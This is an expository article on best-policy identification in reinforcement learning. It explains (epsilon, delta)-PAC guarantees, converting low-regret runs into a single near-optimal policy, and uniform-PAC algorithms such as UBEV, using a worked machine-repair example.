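# Best-policy identification in reinforcement learning: PAC guarantees for a single near-optimal policy

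## The task of learning one good policy

Best-policy identification is a task in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning to make sequences of decisions by trial and error. A learner experiments in an unknown environment, decides when it has enough data, and outputs one policy, a complete rule for choosing actions. This policy must be close to the best possible, except with a small probability of failure that the user chooses beforehand. The learner is judged only on this policy, not on its performance while experimenting.

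The task suits anyone who trains a policy before deploying it, such as an engineer who tunes a controller in a simulator and then installs it. Kaufmann's 2025/26 lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning*, use a clinical study to distinguish this task from the more familiar one of collecting reward while learning. A doctor who wants to cure as many patients as possible during the study will shift them towards whichever treatment looks best so far. If the goal is instead to identify the best treatment quickly, the doctor may have to keep giving some patients the other treatments, because only data on those treatments can rule them out.

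*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) lists clinical trials, autonomous vehicles and policies learned from hospital records as settings where good average performance is not enough. The trial is an awkward example, because Steier worries about assigning a harmful treatment for thousands of episodes while the algorithm converges, and a guarantee on the final policy does not prevent that. Such a guarantee is best suited to problems where mistakes do little harm during training but much more later.

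### Markov decision processes, policies and values

The usual model is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP), described here as in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026). It has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. At step h the learner sees the state s, picks an action a and receives a reward $r_h(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. The environment then moves to state s′ with probability $P_h(s' \mid s,a)$. After H steps the episode ends and a new one starts. The transition probabilities may differ from step to step, so there are SAH separate distributions to learn about.

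A policy π gives an action for each state and step. A deterministic policy always gives the same action there; a stochastic policy gives a probability distribution and draws from it afresh at every step. The value $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from step h to the end of the episode, starting in s and following π. The best achievable values, marked with a star, satisfy the Bellman equations:

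$$Q_h^\star(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{h+1}^\star(s'), \qquad V_h^\star(s) = \max_a Q_h^\star(s,a).$$

Here $Q_h^\star(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and acting optimally afterwards. Since nothing follows the last step, $V_{H+1}^\star = 0$, and anyone who knows the transition probabilities can compute the values from step $H$ back to step 1, a procedure called backward induction. Choosing an action that maximises $Q_h^\star(s,a)$ in every state and at every step gives a single deterministic policy that is optimal from all of them.

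A machine with two states, worn and sound, shows the procedure at work. Each episode has three steps and starts with the machine worn. Running a worn machine pays 0.4 and leaves it worn. Repairing it pays nothing and makes it sound with probability 0.8. Running a sound machine pays 1 and leaves it sound, and repairing a sound one merely wastes a step. Backward induction gives these values, read from the top row down:

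| Step | Worn, run | Worn, repair | Best value if worn | Best value if sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.776 | 1.776 | 3 |

The optimal policy repairs a worn machine at steps 1 and 2 but runs it at step 3, when no time remains to benefit from a repair. Its value from the start is 1.776. A policy that always runs the machine has a value of 1.2, so its shortfall, the optimal value minus its own, is 0.576.

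A mixed policy, or mixture, is a list of policies. At the start of each episode, the user draws one at random and follows it to the end. An even mixture of the optimal policy and the always-run policy has value 1.488, the average of the two policies' values. If the user instead tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between the two policies' actions, the result is a stochastic policy, not a mixture, and its value is 1.504.

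Such objects can be compared through their occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ gives the probability $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ that following $\pi$ leads to state $s$ and action $a$ at step $h$. Under the optimal policy, the machine is sound and running with probability 0.8 at step 2 and 0.96 at step 3. Multiplying each occupancy probability by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's value, 1.776. The occupancy measure of a mixture is the average of its members' measures, and dividing $d_h(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ at step $h$ gives a single stochastic policy with the same measure. For the even mixture, that policy repairs with probability 1/2 at step 1, but only 1/6 if it finds the machine worn at step 2. This conversion requires the true occupancy probabilities, which a learner can only estimate.

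It matters whether a user receives a mixture or one policy drawn from it, even though the average shortfall is the same. A mixture of 95% optimal policy and 5% always-run has a shortfall of about 0.029, but a user who draws one policy and keeps using it has a one-in-twenty chance of a shortfall of 0.576.

### The guarantee on the output

Let π̂ be the policy that the learner hands over and s₁ the start state. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC, for "probably approximately correct", if on every MDP in the class under study

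$$\mathbb{P}\left( V_1^\star(s_1) - V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1) \le \varepsilon \right) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The tolerance ε limits the shortfall, and δ limits the chance that training produces a policy with a larger shortfall. Both concern the expected return, so a policy that meets the requirement can still have bad episodes. Even the optimal policy for the machine earns only 0.4 in the 4% of episodes in which both repairs fail.

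Fixing one start state costs no generality. If episodes start in random states, one can add an artificial first step with a single action that pays nothing and leads to the random start, as Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020) note in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*. They describe an identification algorithm as three parts:

- The sampling rule chooses the policy to play in each episode, using the data so far.
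- The stopping rule decides after each episode whether to end exploration. The number of episodes played by then, τ, is the sample complexity.
- The recommendation rule turns the data into π̂. One natural choice is to estimate the transition probabilities from observed frequencies and to output the policy that is optimal in the estimated MDP.

Correctness can be guaranteed by the stopping and recommendation rules alone. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) gives a pair of such rules that is (ε, δ)-PAC whatever the sampling rule does. A poor sampling rule can delay stopping, perhaps forever, but the guarantee still holds. This is because the theorem bounds the probability that the learner stops *and* recommends a bad policy, so a learner that never stops satisfies it trivially. Bounding the stopping time τ therefore requires a separate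 proof, which is where most of the difficulty in the field lies.

Regret is the main competing measure. If the learner plays policies $\pi^1, \dots, \pi^K$ in K episodes, then

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V_1^\star(s_1) - V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1) \right).$$

Regret sums the learner's shortfall from the optimal value over all episodes, and it can be measured without the learner ever outputting a final policy. Suppose a learner runs the worn machine without repair for ten episodes and then plays the optimal policy for 990. Its regret is 5.76, or less than 0.006 per episode. This is excellent, but it doesn't show which of the thousand policies to install, and the learner cannot compute it without knowing $V^\star$.

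Still, the two measures are related. No policy beats the optimal one, so no term in the sum can be negative, and a low total limits how many bad policies the learner can have played. Most of the policies in a low-regret run must therefore be good, and the only remaining difficulty is picking one. This reasoning fails when a problem has constraints, because a policy that breaks them can earn more reward than the best permissible policy, which makes its term negative.

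### Two meanings of "PAC"

Reinforcement learning took the term PAC from Leslie Valiant's theory of supervised learning and used it in two different senses. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Fiechter (1994) required the learner to produce a policy within ε of optimal from a fixed initial state with probability at least 1 − δ. Kaufmann and colleagues call this task best-policy identification. Fiechter also gave an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and the remaining parameters of the problem. The learner could "reset" to the initial state at any time.

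According to Kaufmann and colleagues, later researchers saw the reset as a limitation, and the field moved to another definition. A robot in one continuing run, for example, cannot always be put back at the start. Kearns and Singh's E³ algorithm still stopped and returned a policy, but that policy only had to be good from the state where the learner stopped. Several of its successors did not return a policy. For these, Sham Kakade's 2003 thesis supplied a different measure, which counts the time steps at which the learner's current policy is more than ε worse than optimal from the current state.

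In *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) built their analysis on this count. They call an algorithm PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of bad steps stays below a polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Ignoring logarithms, their bound for the algorithm R-MAX is $S^2A/(\varepsilon^3(1-\gamma)^6)$ bad steps. The episodic version counts the episodes in which the policy's shortfall exceeds ε.

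Strehl and colleagues point out that such a bound does not limit when the bad steps occur or how bad they are. They contrast it with Valiant's notion, in which the learner makes all its mistakes before committing to an answer. A PAC-MDP learner may behave well for a million steps and then act badly without violating its guarantee, so there may be no point at which an engineer can safely freeze the policy and deploy it. However, the count includes bad steps taken during learning, which Fiechter's guarantee does not cover. Uniform-PAC, a later refinement, bounds the number of bad steps for all values of ε at once.

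The shared name still causes confusion. Steier defines PAC by the quality of the output policy and credits Strehl, Li and Littman with bringing the framework to sequential decisions, although their definition involves no output policy. Those three cite Fiechter as the first to prove that efficient approximate learning is possible. From here on, "(ε, δ)-PAC" means the guarantee on the output policy unless stated otherwise.

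### What changes the number of episodes

Published sample complexities are comparable only when they refer to the same setting. The usual benchmark is the minimax rate, the number of episodes needed on the hardest MDP of a given size. Kaufmann (2025), in the talk *From regret to PAC RL*, cites a lower bound by Domingues and colleagues: for every (ε, δ)-PAC algorithm there is an episodic MDP on which the expected number of episodes is at least a constant times

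$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} \log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Halving ε multiplies this by four, while cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.001 only triples it, so raising confidence takes fewer additional episodes than raising precision. For an MDP of the machine's size and ε = 0.05, the factor in front of the logarithm is 43,200 episodes. This figure is for the worst MDP of that size, not for the machine itself.

**Access to the environment.** An online learner must play whole episodes and can only sample from the states it reaches. A generative model is a simulator that returns a sample transition from any state, action and step on request, so the learner need not explore. Chen and colleagues present a simple method for learning with a generative model. The learner draws on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples for each of the $SAH$ combinations, estimates the transition probabilities, and runs backward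 induction on the estimates. This needs $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ transitions in total, up to logarithmic factors.

This rate is larger than the online rate by a factor of H only because it counts transitions rather than episodes. An online episode contains H transitions, so $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes contain the same number of transitions. In the worst case, then, having to explore does not raise the order of the number of transitions needed. The simulator gives a stronger guarantee, since its policy is within ε of optimal from every state at every step and not just from the start. On a particular MDP, the number of transitions needed with and without a simulator can also differ a lot. A learner that plays the optimal policy on the machine finds it worn at step 3 in only 4% of episodes. To see that state more often, it has to skip repairs on purpose, whereas with a simulator it can sample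 the state directly.

An even weaker form of access gives the learner a single trajectory with no resets. *Best Policy Identification in Linear MDPs* (2022) calls this the forward model.

Many results concern MDPs that never end, in which a reward t steps away is weighted by $\gamma^t$. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, then replaces H. With a generative model, the minimax rate is $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ transitions up to logarithmic factors. This rate is cubic in the horizon, while the episodic rate has a fourth power because the transition probabilities can change at each step, which gives the learner H times as many distributions to estimate.

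Cutting episodes off after $H = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$ steps turns the discounted problem into an episodic one. Kaufmann and colleagues note that an ε-optimal policy for the shortened problem is 2ε-optimal for the original. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, each episode lasts about 690 steps. The learner must also be able to restart. In a third family of problems, a policy's value is its long-run average reward per step.

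In the fixed-confidence setting, the user chooses the allowed probability of error δ, and the algorithm tries to stop as early as it can. In the fixed-budget setting, the user chooses the number of samples, and the algorithm tries to minimize the probability of error. Kaufmann draws this distinction for multi-armed bandits, the special case with one step and no changing state, where the task is to find the best of several actions. The guarantees in the following sections are for the fixed-confidence setting, but some of them set the number of episodes in advance from S, A, H, ε and δ, and so require the worst-case number on every problem. An adaptive stopping rule can finish sooner when the data are clear.

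Setting ε = 0 turns the task into exact identification, in which the learner must return an optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. *Adaptive Sampling for Best Policy Identification in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) points out that a stopping rule built for ε-optimal policies cannot certify the best one unless the user knows the gap between the best and second-best policies and sets ε below it.

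On the machine, a policy that repairs at step 1 and runs the machine from then on differs from the optimal policy only when the first repair fails. That happens in one episode in five and lowers the expected return by 0.08, for an overall shortfall of 0.016. At ε = 0.05, either policy is acceptable. Telling them apart with an ε-rule requires ε below 0.016, which raises $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ from 43,200 to more than 420,000. A learner that does not know the transition probabilities at the start cannot know that ε has to be this small.

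## Drawing a policy at random from a low-regret run

The simplest way to identify a good policy is to run a low-regret algorithm for K episodes, then choose uniformly at random from the K policies it played. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes this method in a short remark, and later work treats it as a baseline to improve on.

UCB-VI, which Azar, Osband and Munos introduced in 2017, is a common choice of low-regret algorithm. Before each episode, it estimates the transition probabilities from the data so far, adds a bonus to the value of actions it has rarely tried, and plays the policy with the highest resulting value. With high probability, its regret after K episodes is at most about $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The average regret per episode is then at most about $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$, so halving this bound takes four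 times as many episodes.

### From average regret to a single policy

Write $\Delta_k = V_1^\star(s_1) - V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1)$ for the shortfall of the policy played in episode k, and let J be a number drawn uniformly from 1 to K after the run. At that point the K shortfalls are fixed, and the draw selects each with probability 1/K. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_J \mid \text{run}] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k = \frac{\mathrm{Regret}(K)}{K}.$$

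The output policy's expected shortfall equals the average regret. Kaufmann derives the same identity for bandits, where a policy is a single action and the learner recommends each action with probability proportional to how often it played that action.

A bandit learner can also simply recommend the action it played most. With A actions, the most-played one is chosen in at least 1/A of the rounds, so its shortfall is at most A times the average shortfall per round. This rule is of little use in an MDP, which has $A^{SH}$ deterministic policies. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are about $10^{60}$ policies, and a learner may never play the same one twice.

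The PAC guarantee concerns the probability of a large shortfall, and Markov's inequality supplies the link. Every draw with a shortfall above ε contributes more than ε to the expectation, and no draw contributes less than zero, so $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{P}(\Delta_J > \varepsilon) \le \mathbb{E}[\Delta_J]$. If the expected regret is at most $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, this gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\Delta_J > \varepsilon) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}(K)]}{K\varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{SAH^3}{K}}.$$

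The right-hand side falls to δ once

$$K \ge \frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}.$$

The argument needs a bound on the expected regret, but the theorem for UCB-VI bounds the regret only with high probability. Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2020), in *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning*, close this gap by bounding what failures add to the expectation. If the regret bound fails with probability δ′, failures add at most δ′H to the expected average shortfall, since the total reward in an episode is at most H. Choosing δ′ = εδ/(2H) limits this addition to εδ/2, which is small enough for the argument, and multiplies the number of episodes by a factor of order $\log(2H/(\varepsilon\delta))$.

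Markov's inequality only applies to quantities that cannot be negative, such as a policy's shortfall. If K policies have an average shortfall of a, at most a fraction a/ε of them can have a shortfall above ε. In the earlier run on the machine, ten episodes used the always-run policy and 990 used the optimal one. The average shortfall was 0.00576, so the inequality guarantees that at most 11.5% of the policies fall short by more than 0.05, while the true share is 1%.

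Shortfalls can be negative only in a problem with constraints. In that case, one policy at −9 could offset nine policies at +1, so the average shortfall would be zero even though a random draw would give a shortfall of 1 nine times in ten.

### Random start states

The derivation assumed that every episode starts in the same state. For starts drawn from a distribution ρ, Chen and colleagues use the artificial first step from the previous section and number it 0. A policy's value from the single state $s_0$ at that step is

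$$V_0^\pi(s_0) = \sum_s \rho(s)\,V_1^\pi(s).$$

The longer problem has a fixed initial state, so the argument applies to it unchanged. Its regret bound has $H + 1$ in place of $H$, which raises $H^3$ by about a third when $H = 10$.

The resulting guarantee holds only on average over start states. Suppose the machine starts each episode worn or sound with equal probability. The always-run policy is optimal for a sound machine and falls 0.576 short of optimal for a worn one, so its average shortfall is 0.288. It therefore counts as ε-optimal at ε = 0.3, even though its shortfall from a worn start is nearly twice ε.

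Jin and colleagues' regret bounds hold even if an adversary picks the start state of each episode, but their conversion to a PAC guarantee requires start states to come from a fixed distribution. A policy that did well from past start states may do poorly if an adversary picks different ones after the learner has stopped.

### The price of confidence

Jin and colleagues state the conversion only for a success probability of 2/3. By Markov's inequality, the chosen policy's shortfall is at most three times the average with that probability. Offsetting this factor of three takes nine times as many episodes, which changes only the constant in the bound. With this conversion, their two versions of Q-learning, which updates action values without estimating transition probabilities, need about $SAH^5/\varepsilon^2$ and $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$ transitions.

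A PAC guarantee can also be converted into a regret bound. A learner that finds an ε-optimal policy within C/ε² steps can play that policy for the rest of a T-step run. A smaller ε means a longer search but smaller losses afterwards, and balancing the two gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Converting regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ into a 1/ε² sample complexity and back therefore gives a worse regret bound than the original.

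Chen and colleagues set the failure probability to δ = 1/log(SAH), which shrinks slowly toward zero as the problem grows. The number of episodes is then $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee is weaker for small problems. With S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, log(SAH) is about 6, so the failure probability is about one in six and the hidden factor of 1/δ² is about 36.

When the user chooses δ, the number of episodes the conversion needs includes an explicit factor of 1/δ². For the same problem with ε = 1, a tenth of the largest possible return, and δ = 0.05, $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ is 40,000 and the conversion needs 16 million episodes, ignoring constants and the extra logarithm. If the factor were only log(1/δ), as in the lower bound, about 120,000 episodes would be enough.

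A sharper analysis cannot remove the 1/δ² if it uses only the regret bound. After one million episodes of this example, the bound allows a total regret of 200,000. A run would satisfy it if 20% of the policies had a shortfall just under 1.0 and the rest were optimal, or if 10% had a shortfall of 1.5 and the rest were optimal. In the second case, a random draw fails one time in ten, twice the permitted rate. At 16 million episodes the bound is 800,000, so at most 5% of the policies can have a shortfall above 1. An actual run of UCB-VI may do far better, but proving so requires information about how the regret is spread over the policies.

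### The mixture and the policy drawn from it

The 120,000 figure does describe something that a low-regret run provides, namely the mixture of all its policies. Suppose that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret is at most $\sqrt{SAH^3K\log(1/\delta)}$. The mixture's shortfall is the average regret, so in every such run it is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{SAH^3\log(1/\delta)}{K}},$$

and this falls to ε after $SAH^3\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. The proof doesn't need Markov's inequality because nobody has yet drawn a policy. The only thing that can go wrong is the run itself, and regret bounds control that risk at logarithmic cost.

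A single policy drawn from the mixture and kept is not guaranteed to be ε-optimal, even if the mixture is. If half the policies in a run have shortfall 0 and the other half 2ε, the mixture has shortfall exactly ε, but a drawn policy has a one-half chance of having shortfall 2ε. Running the algorithm with a smaller δ does not help, because this can happen even when the regret bound holds.

These two claims are easy to confuse. *Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2022) introduces the conversion as averaging the algorithm's policies "or choosing one at random", as if they were equivalent. However, a footnote to the paper's stated goal requires a single ε-optimal policy and excludes a distribution over policies that is only ε-optimal on average. The paper also includes the 1/δ² factor in the conversion's sample complexity.

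Whether a mixture is good enough depends on how the user deploys it. Someone who draws a new policy before every episode will average close to the mixture's value over many episodes. A factory that draws once for each of a thousand machines will also average close to that value across the machines, but those that drew bad policies will perform badly every day. If the factory has only one machine, its performance depends on a single draw and could be far below the mixture's value.

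### Repeating the run and testing the results

A user can get a single policy without the 1/δ² factor in sample complexity by repeating a procedure that succeeds only half the time and testing the resulting policies on new episodes.

1. Run the low-regret algorithm M times from scratch, each time for long enough that the expected average shortfall is at most ε/4. Draw one policy from each run. By Markov's inequality, each of these candidates has a shortfall of at most ε/2 with probability at least 1/2. The chance that all M candidates miss is at most $2^{-M}$, which is δ/2 or less when M is at least $\log_2(2/\delta)$.
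2. Play each candidate for N fresh episodes and record its average return. Returns lie between 0 and H, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, shows that $N = (8H^2/\varepsilon^2)\log(4M/\delta)$ episodes are enough. Except with probability δ/2, all M averages are then within ε/4 of the true values.
3. Output the candidate with the highest average. Errors of ε/4 on both sides of the comparison can make it at most ε/2 worse than the best candidate, whose own shortfall is at most ε/2.

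The output is therefore ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. In the worked example, each run takes 640,000 episodes and M is 6, for 3.84 million episodes of learning. Testing adds about 5,000 episodes per candidate, or 30,000 in total. Testing needs far fewer episodes because estimating the value of a given policy requires only its returns, so the number of episodes does not depend on S or A. Learning must gather data about every state and action that might matter.

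The test needs enough episodes to average out luck. On the machine from the previous section, the optimal policy returns 2 in 80% of episodes, 1 in 16% and 0.4 in 4%, while the always-run policy returns 1.2 every time. Comparing them on a single episode would favour the wrong policy one time in five. For the same reason, a learner cannot simply output the policy from its highest-scoring training episode.

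Separate runs are necessary if the regret bound holds only in expectation, since one unlucky run could make every candidate bad. With a high-probability bound, the learner can draw all its candidates from a single run, made long enough that the average shortfall is at most ε/4 with probability 1 − δ/3. At least half of the policies then have a shortfall of at most ε/2, so $\log_2(3/\delta)$ independent draws will include one of them except with probability δ/3. The remaining δ/3 covers errors in testing the candidates.

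The table compares these options for S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 1. It sets the constant in the regret bound to 1 and drops other logarithmic factors from it.

| What the user receives | Episodes for δ = 0.05 | Episodes for δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| The mixture, with a new draw every episode | 120,000 | 280,000 |
| One random policy, untested | 16 million | 40 billion |
| The best of several policies from separate runs | 3.9 million | 7.1 million |
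| The best of several policies from one run | 2.7 million | 5.2 million |

Testing saves few episodes, if any, when δ is large. At δ = 0.2, a single untested draw needs one million episodes, fewer than either tested version. At δ = 0.001, testing reduces the number of episodes from billions to a few million.

These figures use only the leading term of the regret bound. Chen and colleagues state the UCB-VI theorem with a second term, $S^2AH^3$, which does not grow with K. Here it equals 400,000, and it becomes negligible only after about $S^3AH^3$, or 4 million, episodes. At 120,000 episodes, this term alone would allow an average shortfall of 3.3, more than three times ε. It is negligible in a run of 16 million episodes, but not in the separate runs of 640,000. Chen and colleagues describe later work on reducing this term, including an algorithm called MVP, and the smaller figures apply only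 to an algorithm of that kind.

### Collapsing the mixture into one policy

Another way to avoid the draw is to replace the mixture with a single stochastic policy of the same value, but averaging the members' action probabilities in each state does not generally preserve the value. Suppose an episode has ten steps and gives a reward of 1 at the end if the learner went left every time or right every time. The state records whether all moves so far were left, all were right, or neither. Always going left and always going right are both optimal, so an even mixture of the two is also optimal. The averaged policy goes left or right with probability 1/2 at every step, so it gets the reward with probability only 1/512.

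The conversion through occupancy measures avoids this problem, because it weights each member by how likely it is to reach the state in question. Ménard and colleagues write it as

$$\bar d_h(s,a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_h^{\pi^k}(s,a), \qquad \bar\pi_h(a\mid s) = \frac{\bar d_h(s,a)}{\sum_b \bar d_h(s,b)}.$$

In states that no member reaches, the choice of action does not matter. In the left-right example, only the always-left policy can reach step 2 after a left move, so π̄ always goes left there. It therefore picks its first move at random, repeats it, and always earns the reward.

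This works in general, by induction on the step h. Both π̄ and the mixture start in $s_1$. If they reach each state at step h with the same probabilities, then by construction π̄ also takes each action there as often as the mixture does. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the probabilities agree at step h + 1 too. A policy's value is the sum of its rewards weighted by its occupancy probabilities, so π̄ has exactly the mixture's value.

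The shortfall of π̄ is therefore Regret(K)/K, and the user receives one policy after only $SAH^3\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. But Ménard and colleagues point out that a learner cannot compute π̄ without knowing the transition probabilities. The learner knows which action each of its policies would take in a given state, but the weights on those actions depend on how often each policy would reach that state, which depends on the transition probabilities.

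The learner can estimate the weights from the run. The expected number of times the run visits state s and takes action a at step h is the sum of the corresponding occupancy probabilities. A natural substitute for π̄ therefore plays each action in proportion to how often the learner took it in that state and step. This saves memory because the learner can store SAH counts instead of K policies.

A rough calculation gives the number of episodes needed. After K episodes, the observed frequency of a state-action pair differs from $\bar d_h(s,a)$ by about $\sqrt{\bar d_h(s,a)/K}$. Summed over all pairs at one step, these errors come to at most about $\sqrt{SA/K}$. Misplacing some probability at a given step reduces expected reward by at most H times that probability, and there are H steps, so the total loss is at most about $H^2\sqrt{SA/K}$. This falls to ε after roughly $SAH^4/\varepsilon^2$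 episodes, times a factor logarithmic in 1/δ. By this estimate, the single policy needs about H times as many episodes as the mixture, but avoids the 1/δ² factor.

### A number of episodes fixed in advance

All these methods require the user to choose the run length in advance. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the basic conversion as a low-regret sampling rule with a deterministic stopping rule, which ends the run after a set number of episodes regardless of the data. That number comes from a worst-case regret bound, so the run is no shorter on an easy MDP.

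Some optimistic algorithms have sharper regret bounds, which grow only as log K times a sum that includes one over each action gap. An action's gap is the value lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. Wagenmaker and colleagues apply the conversion to such a bound and get a number of episodes that grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². However, this number depends on the gaps, which a learner facing an unknown MDP does not know.

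For this reason, *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* argues against reading the result as a sample complexity. On an easy problem, the average regret may fall below εδ before the learner has enough data to know that its policy is good. It would be safe to stop then, but only someone who already knew the MDP could identify that point.

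## Bounding bad episodes and the last policy

A low-regret learner outputs a policy chosen at random from those it has played, because a regret bound limits only the total shortfall across episodes. A guarantee on individual episodes could make the random choice unnecessary, either because the latest policy would always be good enough or because the learner could tell which of its policies are good.

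### What a count and a sum leave open

As before, $\Delta_k$ is the shortfall of the policy played in episode k. Let $N_\varepsilon$ be the number of episodes with $\Delta_k > \varepsilon$ in an infinite run. The episodic version of PAC-MDP bounds $N_\varepsilon$ for one value of ε. A regret bound limits the sum of the $\Delta_k$ over the first K episodes, and neither guarantee implies the other.

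On the machine from the first section, the policy that repairs only at step 1 has a shortfall of 0.016. A learner that plays it forever makes no mistakes at ε = 0.05, so it satisfies every bound on $N_{0.05}$. Its regret still grows by 0.016 per episode and reaches 16,000 after a million episodes. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, point out that many PAC algorithms behave like this by design, because they stop learning once they have found an ε-optimal policy. That is enough for a user who only wants one policy at that ε, but running the learner for longer will not produce a better one.

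A footnote in *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (He, Zhou and Gu, 2021) gives an example of the reverse failure. In a version adapted to the machine, the learner plays the always-run policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the optimal policy in all others. Its regret after K episodes is at most $0.576\sqrt{K}$, which is excellent, but $N_{0.05}$ is infinite. One million is a square number, so an engineer who stops after exactly one million episodes and installs the latest policy gets the always-run policy.

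Dann and colleagues use two bandits to prove that no learner can avoid this conflict if the regret bound has to hold in expectation. In the first bandit, two actions give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.55 and 0.50. The second bandit is identical except that the second action's probability is 0.60, so that action is now the better one. Suppose a learner on the first bandit almost always gives up on the second action after at most 20 tries. Any sequence of outcomes from those tries is at least $0.8^{20}$ times as likely on the second bandit as on the first. The learner therefore has a chance of about 1% or more of giving up on the better action in the second bandit, after which it loses 0.05 in expected reward in every later episode.

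If a learner has a 1% chance of a loss that recurs in every later episode, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. To keep expected regret low on every problem, a learner must therefore keep trying every action, so it makes infinitely many mistakes. A regret bound that holds with probability 1 − δ doesn't require infinitely many mistakes, because it may fail on unlucky runs with total probability up to δ.

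### Counting mistakes at every tolerance

Uniform-PAC, which Dann and colleagues introduced in the same paper, limits the number of mistakes at all tolerances simultaneously. An algorithm is uniform-PAC for a given δ if

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\text{for some } \varepsilon > 0,\; N_\varepsilon > F(\varepsilon, \delta)\right) \le \delta,$$

where F is polynomial in S, A, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). The algorithm does not receive ε as an input. In a successful run, only finitely many episodes have a shortfall above 0.1, finitely many above 0.01, and so on, so the shortfalls converge to zero. Neither of the two learners on the machine satisfies this definition.

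Uniform-PAC also implies a regret bound. A shortfall of 0.3 exceeds every ε between 0 and 0.3, so integrating the number of mistakes over ε gives back the sum of the shortfalls. If $N_\varepsilon \le C/\varepsilon^2$ for all ε, then

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \int_0^H \#\{k \le K : \Delta_k > \varepsilon\}\, d\varepsilon \;\le\; \int_0^H \min\left\{K, \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\right\} d\varepsilon \;\le\; 2\sqrt{CK}.$$

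The minimum appears because K episodes cannot contain more than K mistakes. The two limits cross at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{C/K}$, and the area on each side of that point is at most $\sqrt{CK}$. With C of order $SAH^3$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, the same as for UCB-VI. A PAC bound at a single ε gives only the $T^{2/3}$ rate from the previous section, because it bounds the curve's height at only one point.

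### UBEV

UCB-VI is not uniform-PAC because of its bonus. In episode k, an action tried n times gets a bonus of roughly $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. If the learner abandons a bad action after 100 tries, n stays at 100 while log k keeps growing. The bonus eventually exceeds any action gap, so the learner tries the action again, and this happens infinitely often.

The algorithm that Dann and colleagues propose, UBEV, replaces this with a width that depends on the action's own count:

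$$\phi = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln\ln\max\{e, n\} + \ln(18SAH/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Before each episode, UBEV runs backward induction on its estimates. At step h, it adds φ to the estimated reward and (H − h)φ to the estimated value of the next state, caps each at its largest possible value, and picks the action with the highest total. An action's bonus does not change while the action goes untried.

The double logarithm comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far an average strays from its mean over an endless sequence of samples. No confidence bound that holds at every sample size can shrink faster than the rate in this law. The double logarithm also adds little to the bound, since ln ln n is only about 2.6 when n is a million.

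With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a shortfall above ε is at most of order

$$\frac{SAH^4}{\varepsilon^2}\,\min\{1 + \varepsilon S^2A,\; S\}$$

for every ε, up to logarithmic factors. When ε is below $1/(S^2A)$, this is within a factor of H of the lower bound. With 10 states and 4 actions, that means an ε below 0.0025. At ε = 1, the bound is ten times larger than its first factor.

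In simulations on random MDPs, UBEV learned much faster than a version of UCB-VI that differed mainly in its bonus. The same experiment shows that an algorithm with a PAC bound can be impractical as specified. Dann and colleagues had to divide the waiting periods in UCFH, an earlier PAC algorithm, by a million because it would otherwise not have updated its policy once in 10 million episodes, even with five states.

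Jiafan He and colleagues extend uniform-PAC to linear MDPs, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. The usual optimistic methods fit one regression to all past data, so their bonus again contains a log k term. Their algorithm, FLUTE, divides the data into levels. A new observation goes to the lowest level l at which the uncertainty about it exceeds $2^{-l}$. Each observation reduces the uncertainty at its level, so a level can hold only finitely many observations, and its bonus depends on l instead of k. FLUTE computes an optimistic value from each level and uses the smallest. It makes at most about $d^3H^5/\varepsilon^2$ mistakes, regardless of the number of states.

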